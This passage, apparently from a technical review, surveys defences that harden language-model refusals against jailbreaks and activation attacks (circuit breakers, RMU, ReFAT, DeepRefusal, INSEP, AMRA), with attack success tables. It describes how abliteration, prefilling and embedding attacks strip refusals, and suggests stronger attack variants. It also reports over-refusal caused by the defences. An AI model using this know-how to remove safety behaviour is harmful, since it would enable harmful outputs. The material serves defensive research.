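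Here u is a random vector of length 1, drawn once and then held fixed, and c is a large number. RMU moves every dangerous activation towards one arbitrary, distant point. The RMU paper found that lengthening activations in the earlier layers made it hard for later layers to process them, so RMU lengthens them deliberately, whereas in RR the lengthening was unplanned.

The method worked well for unlearning. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the multiple-choice biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2% (guessing would give 25%), while its MMLU score fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. But the unlearning was less precise than the small drop in MMLU suggests, because the model also lost much of its introductory knowledge of virology and computer security.

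RMU's weakness is that someone has to choose c, the target's length. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes a later version, Adaptive RMU, that sets this length in proportion to the length of the original activation. RR avoids the problem because cosine similarity doesn't depend on length. RR also leaves the new direction open. In a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly all directions are at or close to right angles to the original activation, so training can move the activation toward whichever is easiest to reach.

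Zou and colleagues compared the losses on Llama-3, where training with RMU's loss failed to converge. They also tried drawing a new random target at every step. Training failed when the target's entries were centred on zero. It worked when the entries were all positive, but the average attack success rate was 9.7%, compared with 2.5% for RR.

*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) offers an explanation for the last failure. In experiments on a related unlearning method, using a fixed random vector reduced accuracy on hazardous questions from 54.4% to 26.5%. Redrawing the vector at each step prevented unlearning because successive updates pulled in unrelated directions and undid each other. Vectors with only positive entries would partly avoid this problem, because two long vectors with entries drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. Even a target that changes at every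 step therefore keeps pulling in roughly the same direction.

RR's advantage was less clear on Mistral, where RMU's loss gave a lower attack success rate (2.8% against 7.0%) but also a lower MT-Bench score (7.1 against 7.5). RMU's random target seems to harm general performance more, but it is not always a weaker defense.

### Results in 2024

Zou and colleagues tested RR on the chat versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B with direct requests and nine kinds of attack. They used HarmBench's classifier to judge the answers and checked the results by hand. For comparison, they included a Mistral model trained with R2D2. The table gives some of the attack success rates in percent.

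| Attack | Mistral, unmodified | Mistral, R2D2 | Mistral, RR | Llama-3, unmodified | Llama-3, RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Prefilling | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Input embedding | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Representation | 73.7 | 30.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 |
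| Average of all ten tests | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

Prefilling is the most direct test of circuit breakers, because it puts the model past the point where it would have refused. Representation rerouting (RR), the circuit-breaker method, cut the attack's success rate on Llama-3 from 84.9% to 3.3%. R2D2, which is trained against GCG attacks, resisted them better than RR did, but it did much worse against most other attacks.

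The last two attacks act inside the model. The input-embedding attack uses gradients to optimise a few extra vectors at the model's input, which need not match any real token. The representation attack estimates a direction from pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, much as the difference of means does, and adds it to the residual stream at ten layers. This is a plain case of activation perturbation, and it succeeded against the unmodified Llama-3 91.2% of the time. RR cut that to 8.7%, even though its training included no perturbations.

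Both tests were fairly mild. The representation attack added one fixed direction per layer at a single strength for each model, and nobody searched for a perturbation that would defeat RR specifically. None of the ten tests used directional ablation. Zou and colleagues called the input-embedding attack unrealistically strong, which is fair for a hosted model but not for an open-weight one. Other researchers later got far higher success rates with modified versions of this attack.

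RR hardly changed the models' general ability. MT-Bench scores fell from 7.60 to 7.53 on Mistral and from 8.05 to 8.00 on Llama-3, while the model trained with R2D2 scored 6.00. The average over six tests of knowledge and reasoning, including MMLU and GSM8K, stayed at 65.4 on Mistral and fell from 68.8 to 68.3 on Llama-3. Zou and colleagues also released Cygnet, a version of Llama-3 that combines circuit breakers with other ways of controlling activations. Attacks on Cygnet succeeded 0.8% of the time on average, and it scored higher than the original Llama-3 on both measures of ability, but the combination makes it hard to tell how much RR contributed.

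Circuit breakers increased over-refusal. On 500 harmless requests from real conversations, the refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama-3. R2D2's model refused 10.6%. In *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave the published RR version of Llama-3 harmless requests written to look like jailbreaks. It complied with only 52.4%, compared with 92.0% for the original model. An RR model that they trained on different data complied with 89.2% and was nearly as robust, so the training data seems to cause most of the problem. The published model did as well as the original on XSTest, but XSTest was part of its retain set.

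RR may not require knowing the attack in advance, but it does require examples of the kind of answer to block, so the choice of data also limits which harms it covers. Zou and colleagues trained separate versions of Mistral on six categories of harm and attacked each version on all six. Attacks on the version trained on a broad category of harmful content succeeded at most 4.2% of the time in every category. Attacks on the version trained only on chemical and biological harms succeeded 0.4% of the time in that category but 41.4% of the time for illegal activities.

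The method also reduced harmful compliance in two other settings. For a model that accepts images, the attack used gradients to alter each picture so that the model would comply with a harmful prompt. It succeeded 91.0% of the time on the original model and 14.3% with RR. For a Llama-3 agent that could call functions such as sending an email, the attack forced the reply to begin with the name of the function. RR reduced compliance with harmful requests from 82% to 14%, and the score on a test of ordinary function calling rose slightly, from 74.8 to 76.0.

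Zou and colleagues limit their claims to single-turn conversations and to content that a model should never produce. RR doesn't defend against an attack that makes a model mislabel a picture, for example, because no label is harmful in itself. The same limit would apply to an activation perturbation that makes a model more sycophantic or less honest, unless someone can collect examples of that behaviour for the circuit-breaker set. Zou and colleagues suggest doing this for dishonesty and power seeking, but they didn't try it.

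### Reading the activations instead of changing them

If harmful text produces recognisable activations, a developer could monitor for them. Zou and colleagues tested this alternative with probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input. They trained the probes on the same two datasets as RR, checked every token of each answer and replaced the answer with a refusal if the probes flagged any token as harmful. They set the threshold so that the probes flagged about as many harmless conversations as RR refused.

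On Llama-3, a linear probe reduced the average attack success rate over five tests from 32.6% to 9.0%, a probe with two small hidden layers reduced it to 6.8%, and RR reduced it to 3.1%. On Mistral, the average was 19.0% with the linear probe, 14.3% with the larger probe and 11.2% with RR, though the larger probe beat RR on the input-embedding attack (13.0% against 15.7%). The comparison somewhat favours the probes because the attacks weren't designed to fool them.

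A probe doesn't change the model's weights or activations, so it shouldn't make steering any harder. It might be good enough for a hosted model, and a developer could combine it with RR. But it offers almost no protection for an open-weight model, because anyone running the model can leave the probe out, whereas RR's changes are in the weights.

### Later variants

Yousefpour and colleagues' method, RepBend, replaces the cosine with a distance and adds two terms:

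loss = ½‖v_s‖ − α‖v_u‖ − β·cos(A_u) + γ·KL

Here v_s is how far training has moved an activation on safe text, and v_u is how far it has moved one on unsafe text. The first term keeps v_s small, and the second makes v_u large. The third term rewards similarity among the activations on different harmful prompts, which should steer the model towards a consistent refusal instead of random text. The last term is the KL penalty on harmless text, as in LAT.

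In the earlier example, RR's loss is 0 when (1, 0) moves to (0, 2) and still 0 when it moves to (0, 20). The distance moved rises from 2.2 to 20.0, so RepBend keeps rewarding further movement. It even rewards a move to (10, 0), which points in the original direction. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, note that the distance term has no lower limit, so training can diverge unless someone stops it at the right time. Yousefpour and colleagues themselves found the method sensitive to its settings, and the trained models sometimes produced gibberish.

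In the RepBend paper's tests, RepBend resisted attacks much better than RR. Across eight kinds of attack on Llama-3, the average attack success rate was 3.1% against RepBend and 8.6% against the RR model trained for the paper. For the input-embedding attack, the rates were 3.3% against RepBend and 41.7% against RR. Fine-tuning on unsafe data still brought the harmful behaviour back.

Simko and colleagues' own method stops the runaway by comparing distances:

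loss on harmful text = max(0, d(h′, p) − d(h′, h) + m)

Here d is a distance, p is the average of the new activations on harmful text in the batch, and m is a margin. Once the new activation is closer to p than to its old position h by at least m, the loss is zero and stops moving the activation. A matching term keeps harmless activations near their old positions and away from p. Neither RR nor RepBend enforces this separation.

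One version of the method also borrowed an idea from LAT. It inserted a small network at a randomly chosen layer and trained it to alter the activations so that the model would answer harmfully. The defence then trained on these altered activations, which are closer to those of a successful attack than any that a plain harmful request would produce. The table shows the results on Llama-3 as percentages. The attack columns count a request as broken if any of six input-embedding attacks succeeded.

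| Model | Attack success, HarmBench grader | Attack success, StrongReject grader | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 100.0 | 90.2 | 75.4 |
| RR | 90.2 | 29.3 | 75.4 |
| RepBend | 73.2 | 39.0 | 49.1 |
| Simko and colleagues' method | 65.9 | 12.2 | 74.3 |
| The same with internal attacks in training | 75.6 | 4.9 | 74.9 |

The two graders disagree about whether RepBend is better than RR and whether the internal attacks helped. Simko and colleagues think that HarmBench's grader tends to judge an answer by its opening words, even if the rest is nonsense. RR should produce answers that start coherently and then turn into nonsense, so HarmBench probably overstates the harm that gets through. The sample was also only 41 requests, so the fall from 12.2% to 4.9% is a difference of three requests. The drop in RepBend's mathematics score is much harder to attribute to chance, and it shows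 that a defence can do well against attacks while damaging an ability unrelated to harm.

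## How is refusal trained to survive the removal of its direction?

LAT and circuit breakers never expose a model to directional ablation during training. A more direct defence removes the refusal direction during training and rewards the model for refusing without it. Anyone can still measure the direction in the finished model, but removing it should no longer be enough to get harmful answers. Other researchers instead try to prevent the direction from being measured.

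### Refusal feature adversarial training

Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, developed a method of this kind called ReFAT. "Refusal feature" is their name for the refusal direction. The training works as follows:

1. Every four steps, run 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests through the current model and recompute the difference of means at each layer, using the last token of the user's message.
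2. Run a batch of harmful requests. With probability p, remove the direction from the activations in the last three-quarters of the layers.
3. Adjust the weights to make a refusal more likely, with or without the removal.
4. Train on harmless requests with helpful answers, leaving the activations alone.

The loss has one term for each case:

loss = −p log P(refusal | direction removed) − (1 − p) log P(refusal) − log P(helpful answer to a harmless request)

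Suppose a model refuses a harmful request with probability 0.9, but only 0.2 once the direction is removed. With p = 0.5, the first two terms are −0.5 ln 0.2 and −0.5 ln 0.9, or about 0.80 and 0.05. The ablated case therefore contributes nearly all of their sum, so training mainly pushes the model to refuse based on whatever other signs of harm remain in its activations. Yu and colleagues tried several values of p and found that 0.5 gave the best balance between ordinary and attacked requests. They recompute the direction during training because every change to the weights changes the activations, so an estimate from the start would soon be out of date.

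Yu and colleagues test their model with a slightly different attack from the ablation that Arditi and colleagues used, setting the component along the refusal direction to its average on harmless prompts instead of to zero. If that average is 1 and the direction is (1, 0), the activation (3, 1) becomes (1, 1) instead of (0, 1). In Llama-3 8B, the harmless average is not close to zero, and zeroing the component noticeably damaged the model's output in early experiments. They left this correction out of training because it slowed the process and made little difference.

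### Do other attacks work like ablation?

ReFAT can only protect against jailbreak prompts if they affect the model in much the same way as ablation does. Arditi and colleagues saw this with one adversarial suffix on one small model. Yu and colleagues looked for it in Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, using GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN (a genetic algorithm that evolves jailbreak prompts) and a fixed set of handwritten templates. For each attack, they measured how much the successful prompts shifted the average activation. In all three models, the shift lined up with the reversed refusal direction far better than chance would predict.

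They then reran the successful prompts while holding the component along the refusal direction at its average for the original harmful requests. This stopped most of the attacks, and MMLU scores fell by less than one point in each model. But adding the refusal direction makes a model refuse even a question about yoga, so restoring it would probably block an attack regardless of how the attack worked. The measured shifts are better evidence that the attacks suppress the direction, though they don't rule out other effects.

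Yu and colleagues also argue that ablation approximates the worst perturbation an attacker could find, which would make LAT's gradient search unnecessary. For each HarmBench request that a model refused, they ranked the refusal direction against 99 random vectors of the same length by their effect on how likely the model was to refuse rather than comply. They concluded that directions from the last few layers come close to the worst case.

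Beating random vectors is too easy a test to support that conclusion, because random vectors have so little effect in a space with thousands of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, the most damaging of 99 random vectors typically has a cosine of only about 0.04 with the worst direction. In a linear model, a vector with a cosine of 0.1 would almost certainly beat all 99 while doing a tenth of the possible damage. A comparison with perturbations found by gradient search would have been much more informative.

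Even if ablation isn't the worst case, it takes much less compute than LAT's search. Each step of that search requires a forward pass and a backward pass to get the gradient. ReFAT needs only averages, which take forward passes alone. It runs 64 extra requests every four steps, which averages 16 per step, or half a batch when the batch size is 32. Yu and colleagues count 2.5 passes per training step with ReFAT, 22 with LAT and 2,572 with R2D2.

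### What ReFAT achieved

Yu and colleagues tested the models on 400 harmful requests, half from HarmBench and half from a similar collection, AdvBench. The table gives attack success rates on Llama-3 8B in percent, averaged over three automatic graders.

| Attack | Unmodified | Refusal training | R2D2 | LAT | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 10.4 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 3.3 | 7.6 |
| GCG | 27.1 | 28.3 | 22.5 | 9.1 | 13.3 |
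| PAIR | 29.9 | 29.1 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 11.5 |
| AutoDAN | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Handwritten templates | 7.1 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| Ablation | 53.3 | 50.8 | 43.9 | 45.0 | 10.4 |

LAT and ReFAT are about equal over the five tests that use text, averaging 7.9% and 7.8%. They differ in the last row, where LAT barely reduced the success of ablation while ReFAT reduced it by four-fifths. The comparison isn't entirely fair to LAT, because Yu and colleagues used the model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released instead of training one on their own data, and because ReFAT was tested against almost the same attack it had trained on. Even so, ablation succeeded on 21.1% of requests to the hardened Mistral and 18.8% to the hardened Gemma, down from 85.6% and 92.8%.

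The side effects were small. On Llama-3, MMLU fell from 65.9 to 65.2 and MT-Bench from 7.24 to 6.98. Llama-3's compliance with XSTest's harmless requests stayed at about 97%, but Mistral's fell from 92.4% to 88.4%, even though the training data included other examples from XSTest.

Under ablation, the hardened Llama-3 often started in the same cheerful tone as the original but then refused. Asked how to steal someone's identity, it joked about the request before refusing. So the ablation still affected the model's tone, but no longer determined whether it refused.

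Some of the GCG attacks that still worked made the model answer in Italian or in slang. Yu and colleagues used ordinary English instructions as the harmless prompts for their estimates of the direction, and they suggest using more varied prompts.

### Random ablation and harmful openings

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, cite earlier work that found the first refusal token typically appears within the first 20 tokens of an answer. When they prefilled the answers to 100 requests with harmful opening words, longer openings produced more harmful answers. Their method, DeepRefusal, therefore combines ablation of the refusal direction with prefilling. Part of its training data places 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal, so the model has to learn to stop after it has begun to comply.

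DeepRefusal also randomizes where it ablates the direction. It selects each layer with probability p, then each token position within a selected layer with probability p, so it ablates any given activation with probability p². If p were 0.5, for example, it would ablate a quarter of the activations on average. The ablation covers tokens in both the prompt and the answer.

This gives the model a way to pass the training without learning to refuse when the direction is absent. If one layer loses the component, a later layer that escaped ablation can write it back into the residual stream. Xie and colleagues describe their aim as getting the model to rebuild its refusal mechanism. But abliteration affects every layer, so none can restore the component, and random ablation almost never reproduces this condition. In a 32-layer model with p = 0.5, the chance of selecting every layer at once is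 about one in four billion. Resistance to full ablation therefore has to generalise from partial ablation. Xie and colleagues report that it does, and that DeepRefusal reduced attack success rates by about 95% across four model families and six attacks, including prefilling and attacks on the refusal direction.

They also differed from ReFAT by using a single direction measured before training, after checking that adding and removing it both controlled refusal. They had tried updating the direction during training, but the new estimates were unstable and often failed that check. A fixed direction guarantees that ablation initially removes something relevant to refusal, but the refusal signal can move elsewhere as training continues. ReFAT updates its direction to follow such movement, but doesn't check that each new estimate still controls refusal.

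DeepRefusal applies ablation to harmless examples too. ReFAT removes the direction only from harmful requests, so a model could learn to refuse when the component along that direction is unusually low. This shortcut probably doesn't explain ReFAT's results, because Yu and colleagues' test attack sets the component to a value typical of harmless requests. The shortcut could still affect results against other versions of the attack, and training on ablated harmless requests discourages it.

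### Removing only the most consistent entries

The difference of means includes some noise from the particular prompts used to compute it. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) try to exclude this noise with LATPC, the method they present in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*. LATPC pairs each harmful request with a harmless one, takes the difference between their activations, and keeps the entries that vary least from pair to pair.

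Suppose two pairs give the differences (3, 4) and (3, −2). Their mean is (3, 1), but only the first entry is the same in both pairs; the second changes from 4 to −2. LATPC keeps only the first entry, which gives (3, 0). It then subtracts a multiple of this vector from the activations on harmful requests and trains the model to refuse anyway.

Robustness improved as LATPC kept more entries, up to about 80%, and then got worse, so the best setting discards only the noisiest fifth. The method also treats each entry separately, although a model can spread a concept over many entries that each vary a lot.

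LATPC has a second part that operates while the model runs. Training against ablation makes models refuse more harmless requests, particularly those that sound harmful. To reduce this, Yi and colleagues train a linear classifier at each layer to recognise such requests, then move the activation just far enough for the classifier to label it harmless. On Mistral, this reduced over-refusal from 83.1% to 45.0%, though the unmodified model refused only 22.5%.

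The correction makes the selection of entries hard to judge. The table compares attack success rates, in percent, for LATPC and for Yi and colleagues' own version of ReFAT, both on Llama-3 8B. The adaptive attack searches at random for a prompt template and wording that work on the target model.

| Test | Unmodified | ReFAT | LATPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, HarmBench | 62.4 | 23.9 | 17.0 |
| Adaptive attack, HarmBench | 91.8 | 88.1 | 13.8 |
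| Adaptive attack, AdvBench | 76.0 | 65.0 | 63.0 |
| Average of six tests, AdvBench | 34.9 | 19.1 | 15.5 |

LATPC looks far better than ReFAT in the second row, but without the correction its rate there was 67.9%. Surprisingly, most of the advantage therefore came from the correction, which was designed to make the model less cautious. On Mistral, the correction made the attack more successful. The advantage also almost disappeared on AdvBench, with the same trained model. Weighting the entries may help a little, but these results don't establish a large benefit. All the attacks act through the prompt, so they don't test whether LATPC resists ablation better than ReFAT does.

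### Changing the text of the refusal

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) change the refusals a model is trained on instead of attacking the model during training. Chat models tend to refuse with the same short formula whatever the request. The researchers suspected that this concentrates refusal in one direction, and that more varied refusals would spread it out.

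They collected 4,289 harmful requests and had GPT-4o write a long refusal for each. Every refusal begins with a neutral overview of the topic, then declines, then gives an ethical reason. For example, a refusal to help with phishing first explains what email spoofing is. They combined these with 5,711 ordinary instructions and their answers, and fine-tuned three chat models on the mixture.

They then estimated new refusal directions in each fine-tuned model and abliterated the model along each one. The table gives results for the direction that reduced refusal most while keeping at least 70% of the answers coherent. Refusal is the percentage of 550 harmful questions that an automatic grader counted as refused.

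| Model | Refusal before | Refusal after | Coherence after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100.0 | 20.7 | 100.0 | 47.5 | 46.8 |
| with extended refusals | 100.0 | 92.7 | 89.1 | 46.4 | 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1 | 15.1 | 100.0 | 65.6 | 64.0 |
| with extended refusals | 100.0 | 90.9 | 98.7 | 65.0 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8 | 13.6 | 100.0 | 60.9 | 59.6 |
| with extended refusals | 100.0 | 96.7 | 96.2 | 59.6 | 54.4 |

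Abliteration reduced refusal by 78 to 80 points in the original models and by at most 9.1 points in the fine-tuned ones. Refusal rates for the fine-tuned models were similar under a different grader, between 89.3% and 94.6%. Abliteration also did more damage to the fine-tuned models. All of them lost some coherence, and Llama-2 lost almost five points on MMLU as well. This damage is good for defenders, because it leaves whoever performs the abliteration with a worse model. The fine-tuning itself lowered scores by at most 1.3 points, though it also made refusals longer.

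The reason for the resistance is less certain. Abu Shairah and colleagues compared their models with the originals, but not with models fine-tuned to give short refusals to the same requests, so the extra training may account for part of the effect. They also point out that the fine-tuned models keep harmful and harmless prompts further apart when abliterated, but this holds only for the two Qwen models, not for Llama-2. In Llama-2, the distance between the two groups' average activations was 83.3 in the abliterated original, which mostly complied, and 61.0 in the abliterated version with extended refusals, which mostly refused.

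Another possibility is that the fine-tuned models compute whether to refuse later. The attack estimates the direction from activations on the prompt, before the answer begins. A model that always starts with a neutral overview doesn't need to compute this until the overview ends, so the activations on the prompt may contain only part of the refusal signal. If so, an attacker might do better by estimating the direction from activations in the answer, just before the explicit refusal. Abu Shairah and colleagues didn't test that attack.

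### Varied first words and stable rank

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) explains more precisely how the wording of refusals could affect the refusal direction. Training a model to begin an answer with a particular token pushes its last activation towards that token's vector in the output layer. If every refusal in the training data begins with "I", every example pushes the activation the same way, whereas refusals with different first words push it in different directions.

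To measure the spread, Labunets takes the activation on each harmful prompt, subtracts the average activation on harmless prompts, and stacks the results as the rows of a matrix M. The stable rank of M is

stable rank = ‖M‖_F² / ‖M‖₂²

The numerator is the sum of the squared entries, and the denominator is the largest part of that sum that lies along any single direction. The stable rank is 1 when all the rows lie along one line, and k when they are spread evenly over k perpendicular directions.

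If the rows are (3, 0) and (3, 0), the squared entries sum to 18, all of it along the first axis, so the stable rank is 18/18 = 1. Rows of (3, 1) and (3, −1) give 20/18, or about 1.1. Rows of (3, 0) and (0, 3) give 18/9 = 2.

Ablating the average direction removes everything in the first case. In the last case, the average is (1.5, 1.5), and ablating its direction leaves (1.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, 1.5). Each prompt's vector retains half its squared length, which may be enough for the model to keep refusing.

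Stable rank can be calculated in a similar way for the first tokens of the refusals. If each refusal is a row with a 1 in the column for its first token and 0 elsewhere, the stable rank equals 1 divided by the share of refusals that start with the most common token. It is 1 when every refusal starts with the same token and 16 when 16 first tokens are equally common. Later parts of the computation reduce this spread considerably. In OLMo-2 1B, the model that Labunets studied, the activations on ordinary sets of harmful prompts had stable ranks of only about 1 to 3.

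In the main experiment, Labunets paired 40 harmless chemistry questions with refusals and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each level of variety in the refusals' first words, from 1 to 16 different words. He compared the copies when each first refused at least 60% of the questions. Copies trained on more varied openings had higher stable ranks, and ablation reduced their refusals by less. The same pattern appeared without fine-tuning when he selected groups of harmful prompts that the model already refused in different words.

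This may also help explain Abu Shairah and colleagues' results, because answers that open with an overview of their topic rarely start with the same word. But nobody has shown that their models have a higher stable rank. Labunets studied only one small model and tested only attacks that remove a single direction. If refusal occupies three directions, an attacker can try removing all three, and Labunets considers varied wording unlikely to be a complete defence.

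### Attacks along other directions

All these methods share the weakness that they train or test the model against only one way of finding the refusal direction, the difference of means. Someone with the weights can use different prompts, remove several directions, or use gradients to search the finished model for a new direction.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Beyond the Support*, show that there may be many such directions. They looked for vectors that cause large and consistent changes at a later layer when added at an early one. The search used no jailbreaks or harmful answers, and penalised vectors for resembling one another. Of the 128 vectors found for Llama-3 8B, an average of 62 got the model to answer a given harmful request. Their average cosine similarity was 0.06, so most were nearly perpendicular to one another. Training a model to keep refusing after one direction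 is removed doesn't obviously protect it against the others.

Chen and colleagues use these vectors to simulate jailbroken activations during training. The inner step starts from activations on refused requests and searches for vectors that lead to states the current defence can't easily correct. The outer step improves the defence on those states. This resembles LAT, except that it searches for many different changes instead of targeting one specific bad answer. A version that searched only for changes that made the answer start with a set compliant phrase covered fewer kinds of real jailbreak and protected the model less well.

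The defence itself is a small separate network. It assigns a score f(h) to each activation, high for states that lead to refusal and low for others, and the system moves the activation uphill in a few steps:

h → h + η∇f(h)

η is the step size. Training makes the gradient ∇f(h) large near jailbroken states and close to zero near harmless ones, so the steps should barely change the states produced by ordinary requests.

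On Mistral 7B, the new defence reduced the average StrongReject score for six kinds of jailbreak prompt from 59.7% to 5.3%, about the same as circuit breakers (5.4%) and slightly better than LAT (6.7%). It refused 20.7% of harmless borderline requests, compared with 83.3% for circuit breakers and 32.3% for LAT, although the new defence's training data included requests from the same collection. When the researchers optimised GCG prompts against the defence itself, the score for that attack rose from 7.1% to 15.5%, still far below the undefended model's 63.3%.

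However, Chen and colleagues leave the model's weights unchanged. Anyone running an open-weight model can delete the extra network, just as they can delete Zou and colleagues' probes, and get back the original model with its refusal direction intact. Training the weights against the simulated states might avoid this, but Chen and colleagues didn't try it.

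## Can the refusal direction be hidden from those who try to measure it?

Models trained with ReFAT or DeepRefusal still produce clearly different average activations for harmful and harmless prompts, so an attacker can still measure a refusal direction in them. Four methods from 2026 are designed to disrupt this measurement. INSEP makes the two groups of activations overlap, AMRA replaces the refusal signal with random vectors, and DDO and Bait-and-Recover distort the estimate with false signals.

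### Making the two groups overlap

INSEP, which Brugere and colleagues developed, trains a model to lower a separability score. Let p be how far an activation lies along the refusal direction, p = h·r. Then

separability = (mean p on harmful prompts − mean p on harmless prompts)² / (variance of p on harmful prompts + variance of p on harmless prompts)

If the harmful mean is 4, the harmless mean is 0 and both variances are 1, the score is 16/2 = 8. If the harmful mean moves to 1, the score falls to 1/2 = 0.5 and the groups overlap heavily. Halving every activation wouldn't change the score, because it would divide the top and bottom of the fraction by four. Raising both variances to 16 while keeping the means at 4 and 0 would also lower the score to 0.5. Training Llama-3.2 1B both brought the means closer together and spread the activations out. At one middle layer, the gap between the means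 fell from 2.13 to 0.09 on average, while the standard deviation rose from 0.39 to 1.33.

One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and record their activations at the last token.
2. Find the axis along which the harmful prompts lie farthest from the average harmless one, relative to their spread.
3. Keep the 64 prompts from each group that are easiest to separate along this axis.
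4. Recompute the refusal direction from those prompts and calculate the separability at each layer.
5. Adjust a LoRA adapter to lower the separability, averaged over all the chosen layers or only the worst of them, together with three losses that preserve the model's behaviour.

The third step is adversarial because it picks the prompts on which the defence is currently weakest. Suppose three harmful prompts lie at 2, 5 and 6 on the axis and three harmless ones at 0, 1 and 4, and the step keeps two of each. Keeping the harmful prompts at 5 and 6 and the harmless ones at 0 and 1 gives a score of 25/0.5 = 50, while keeping those at 2 and 6 and at 0 and 4 gives only 4/8 = 0.5. The best choice from each group is always a run of neighbouring values, so the search compares only 4,225 combinations. The axis has to be fixed before the prompts are chosen because, with more dimensions than prompts,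 some direction separates any batch perfectly.

The full loss is

loss = λ_d × (separability / separability before training) + λ_r R + λ_c C + λ_p P

R is low when the model is likely to give its original refusals to harmful prompts, and C is low when it is likely to give its original answers to harmless ones. Both leave out prompts that the original model handled wrongly. P rewards refusal after a compliant opening such as "Sure, here is", chosen at random from 86 variants. The λs set the weight of each term.

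Brugere and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5 7B several times, leaving out one term each time. The harm scores below come from a StrongReject classifier and run from 0 to 1.

| Version | Harm after ablation | Harm after prefilling | Share of coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| Full INSEP | 0.05 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Without the separability term | 0.38 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
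| Without R (refusals) | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Without C (ordinary answers) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| Without P (compliant openings) | 0.27 | 0.06 | 1.00 |

The separability term matters most against ablation, but the other terms alone cut harm by about half, so the overlap explains only part of the protection. Leaving out C gives the lowest harm after ablation, but only because the model's output is often incoherent. Choosing prompts adversarially helped less than one might expect, since with random prompts harm after ablation rose from 0.05 to 0.11 and the results of the other attacks hardly changed.

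### How a model can refuse without the direction

On new prompts, the chance that a random harmful prompt lay farther along the estimated direction than a random harmless one fell from 99.7% to 48.8% in Llama-3.2 1B, about what guessing would give. The model still refuses, but a developer who measures the direction to steer the model would get the same poor estimate.

A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose two harmful prompts produce the activations (2, 3) and (−1, −3), and two harmless ones produce (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The means are (0.5, 0) and (0, 0), so the estimated direction is (1, 0), and the two groups overlap along it. Ablating that direction leaves (0, 3) and (0, −3) for the harmful prompts and (0, 0) for the harmless ones. A later layer can still refuse whenever the second entry is far from zero, whether positive or negative. MLPs can compute such a rule because they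 aren't linear. Real models may do something else, but Brugere and colleagues infer that some structure of this general kind carries refusal, since refusal persists after the estimated direction is removed.

The estimate also becomes less stable. In the original model, directions estimated from separate sets of 300 prompts per group had an average cosine similarity of 0.99. After INSEP, the average was about 0.8, so part of what an attacker removes depends on which prompts they used.

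Harmful and harmless prompts remain easy to tell apart in other ways. A linear classifier that accounts for the spread of the activations as well as their means finds a direction that ranks a harmful prompt above a harmless one 99.9% of the time. Removing this direction raised the original model's harm score from 0.08 to 0.40, but the INSEP model's score was only 0.04 after removal. Brugere and colleagues conclude that the direction reflects what a prompt is about rather than the decision to refuse. The direction already separates harmful from harmless prompts at the first layer, before the model could have made that decision.

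Linear concept erasure is more thorough. One method, INLP, trains a linear classifier to detect a concept, removes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats. Another, LEACE, changes the activations as little as possible while provably preventing every linear classifier from detecting the concept. Brugere and colleagues argue that applying either to refusal would delete the behaviour too. This seems right for a finished model, because removing the difference of means already makes an ordinary model comply, and its later layers haven't been trained to recognise harm in another way. INSEP changes the weights while penalising lost refusals, so the model can learn to rely on another signal as the old one fades.

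INSEP still protected the model when the attack used prompts unrelated to the training data. Ablation then gave a harm score of 0.03, compared with 0.49 for the original model. INSEP was less effective at other token positions, because it normally trains only on the last one. When the attacker could choose any layer and any of the last five positions, the worst-case harm was 0.33. Training on all five positions reduced this to 0.13, but took 500 steps instead of 150. INSEP also ranked first on average in the researchers' own benchmark of seven defences.

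### Random aliases

Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, edits the weights directly, without fine-tuning. This method, AMRA, changes the matrices that write to the residual stream. If a matrix would have written the vector v, and r is a refusal direction of length 1, the edited matrix writes

v + (r·v)(a − r)

where a is a vector of random numbers, the alias. With v = (3, 1), r = (1, 0) and a = (0.1, 0.8), the result is (3, 1) + 3(−0.9, 0.8) = (0.3, 3.4). The refusal component has nearly gone, and the alias carries its strength instead.

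Later layers would process the new vector incorrectly, so AMRA also corrects every matrix that reads from the residual stream. It runs sample prompts with and without the aliases and fits a correction that maps the altered activations back towards the originals. The model should then behave almost as before.

The alias contains the same information as the original signal, so a new difference of means should be able to detect it. The protection probably depends on different matrices having different aliases, so that no single direction covers them all. Truong's test remeasured the direction in the edited models before abliterating them. In the results below, a higher refusal score means a stronger tendency to refuse, and MMLU and GSM8K are percentages.

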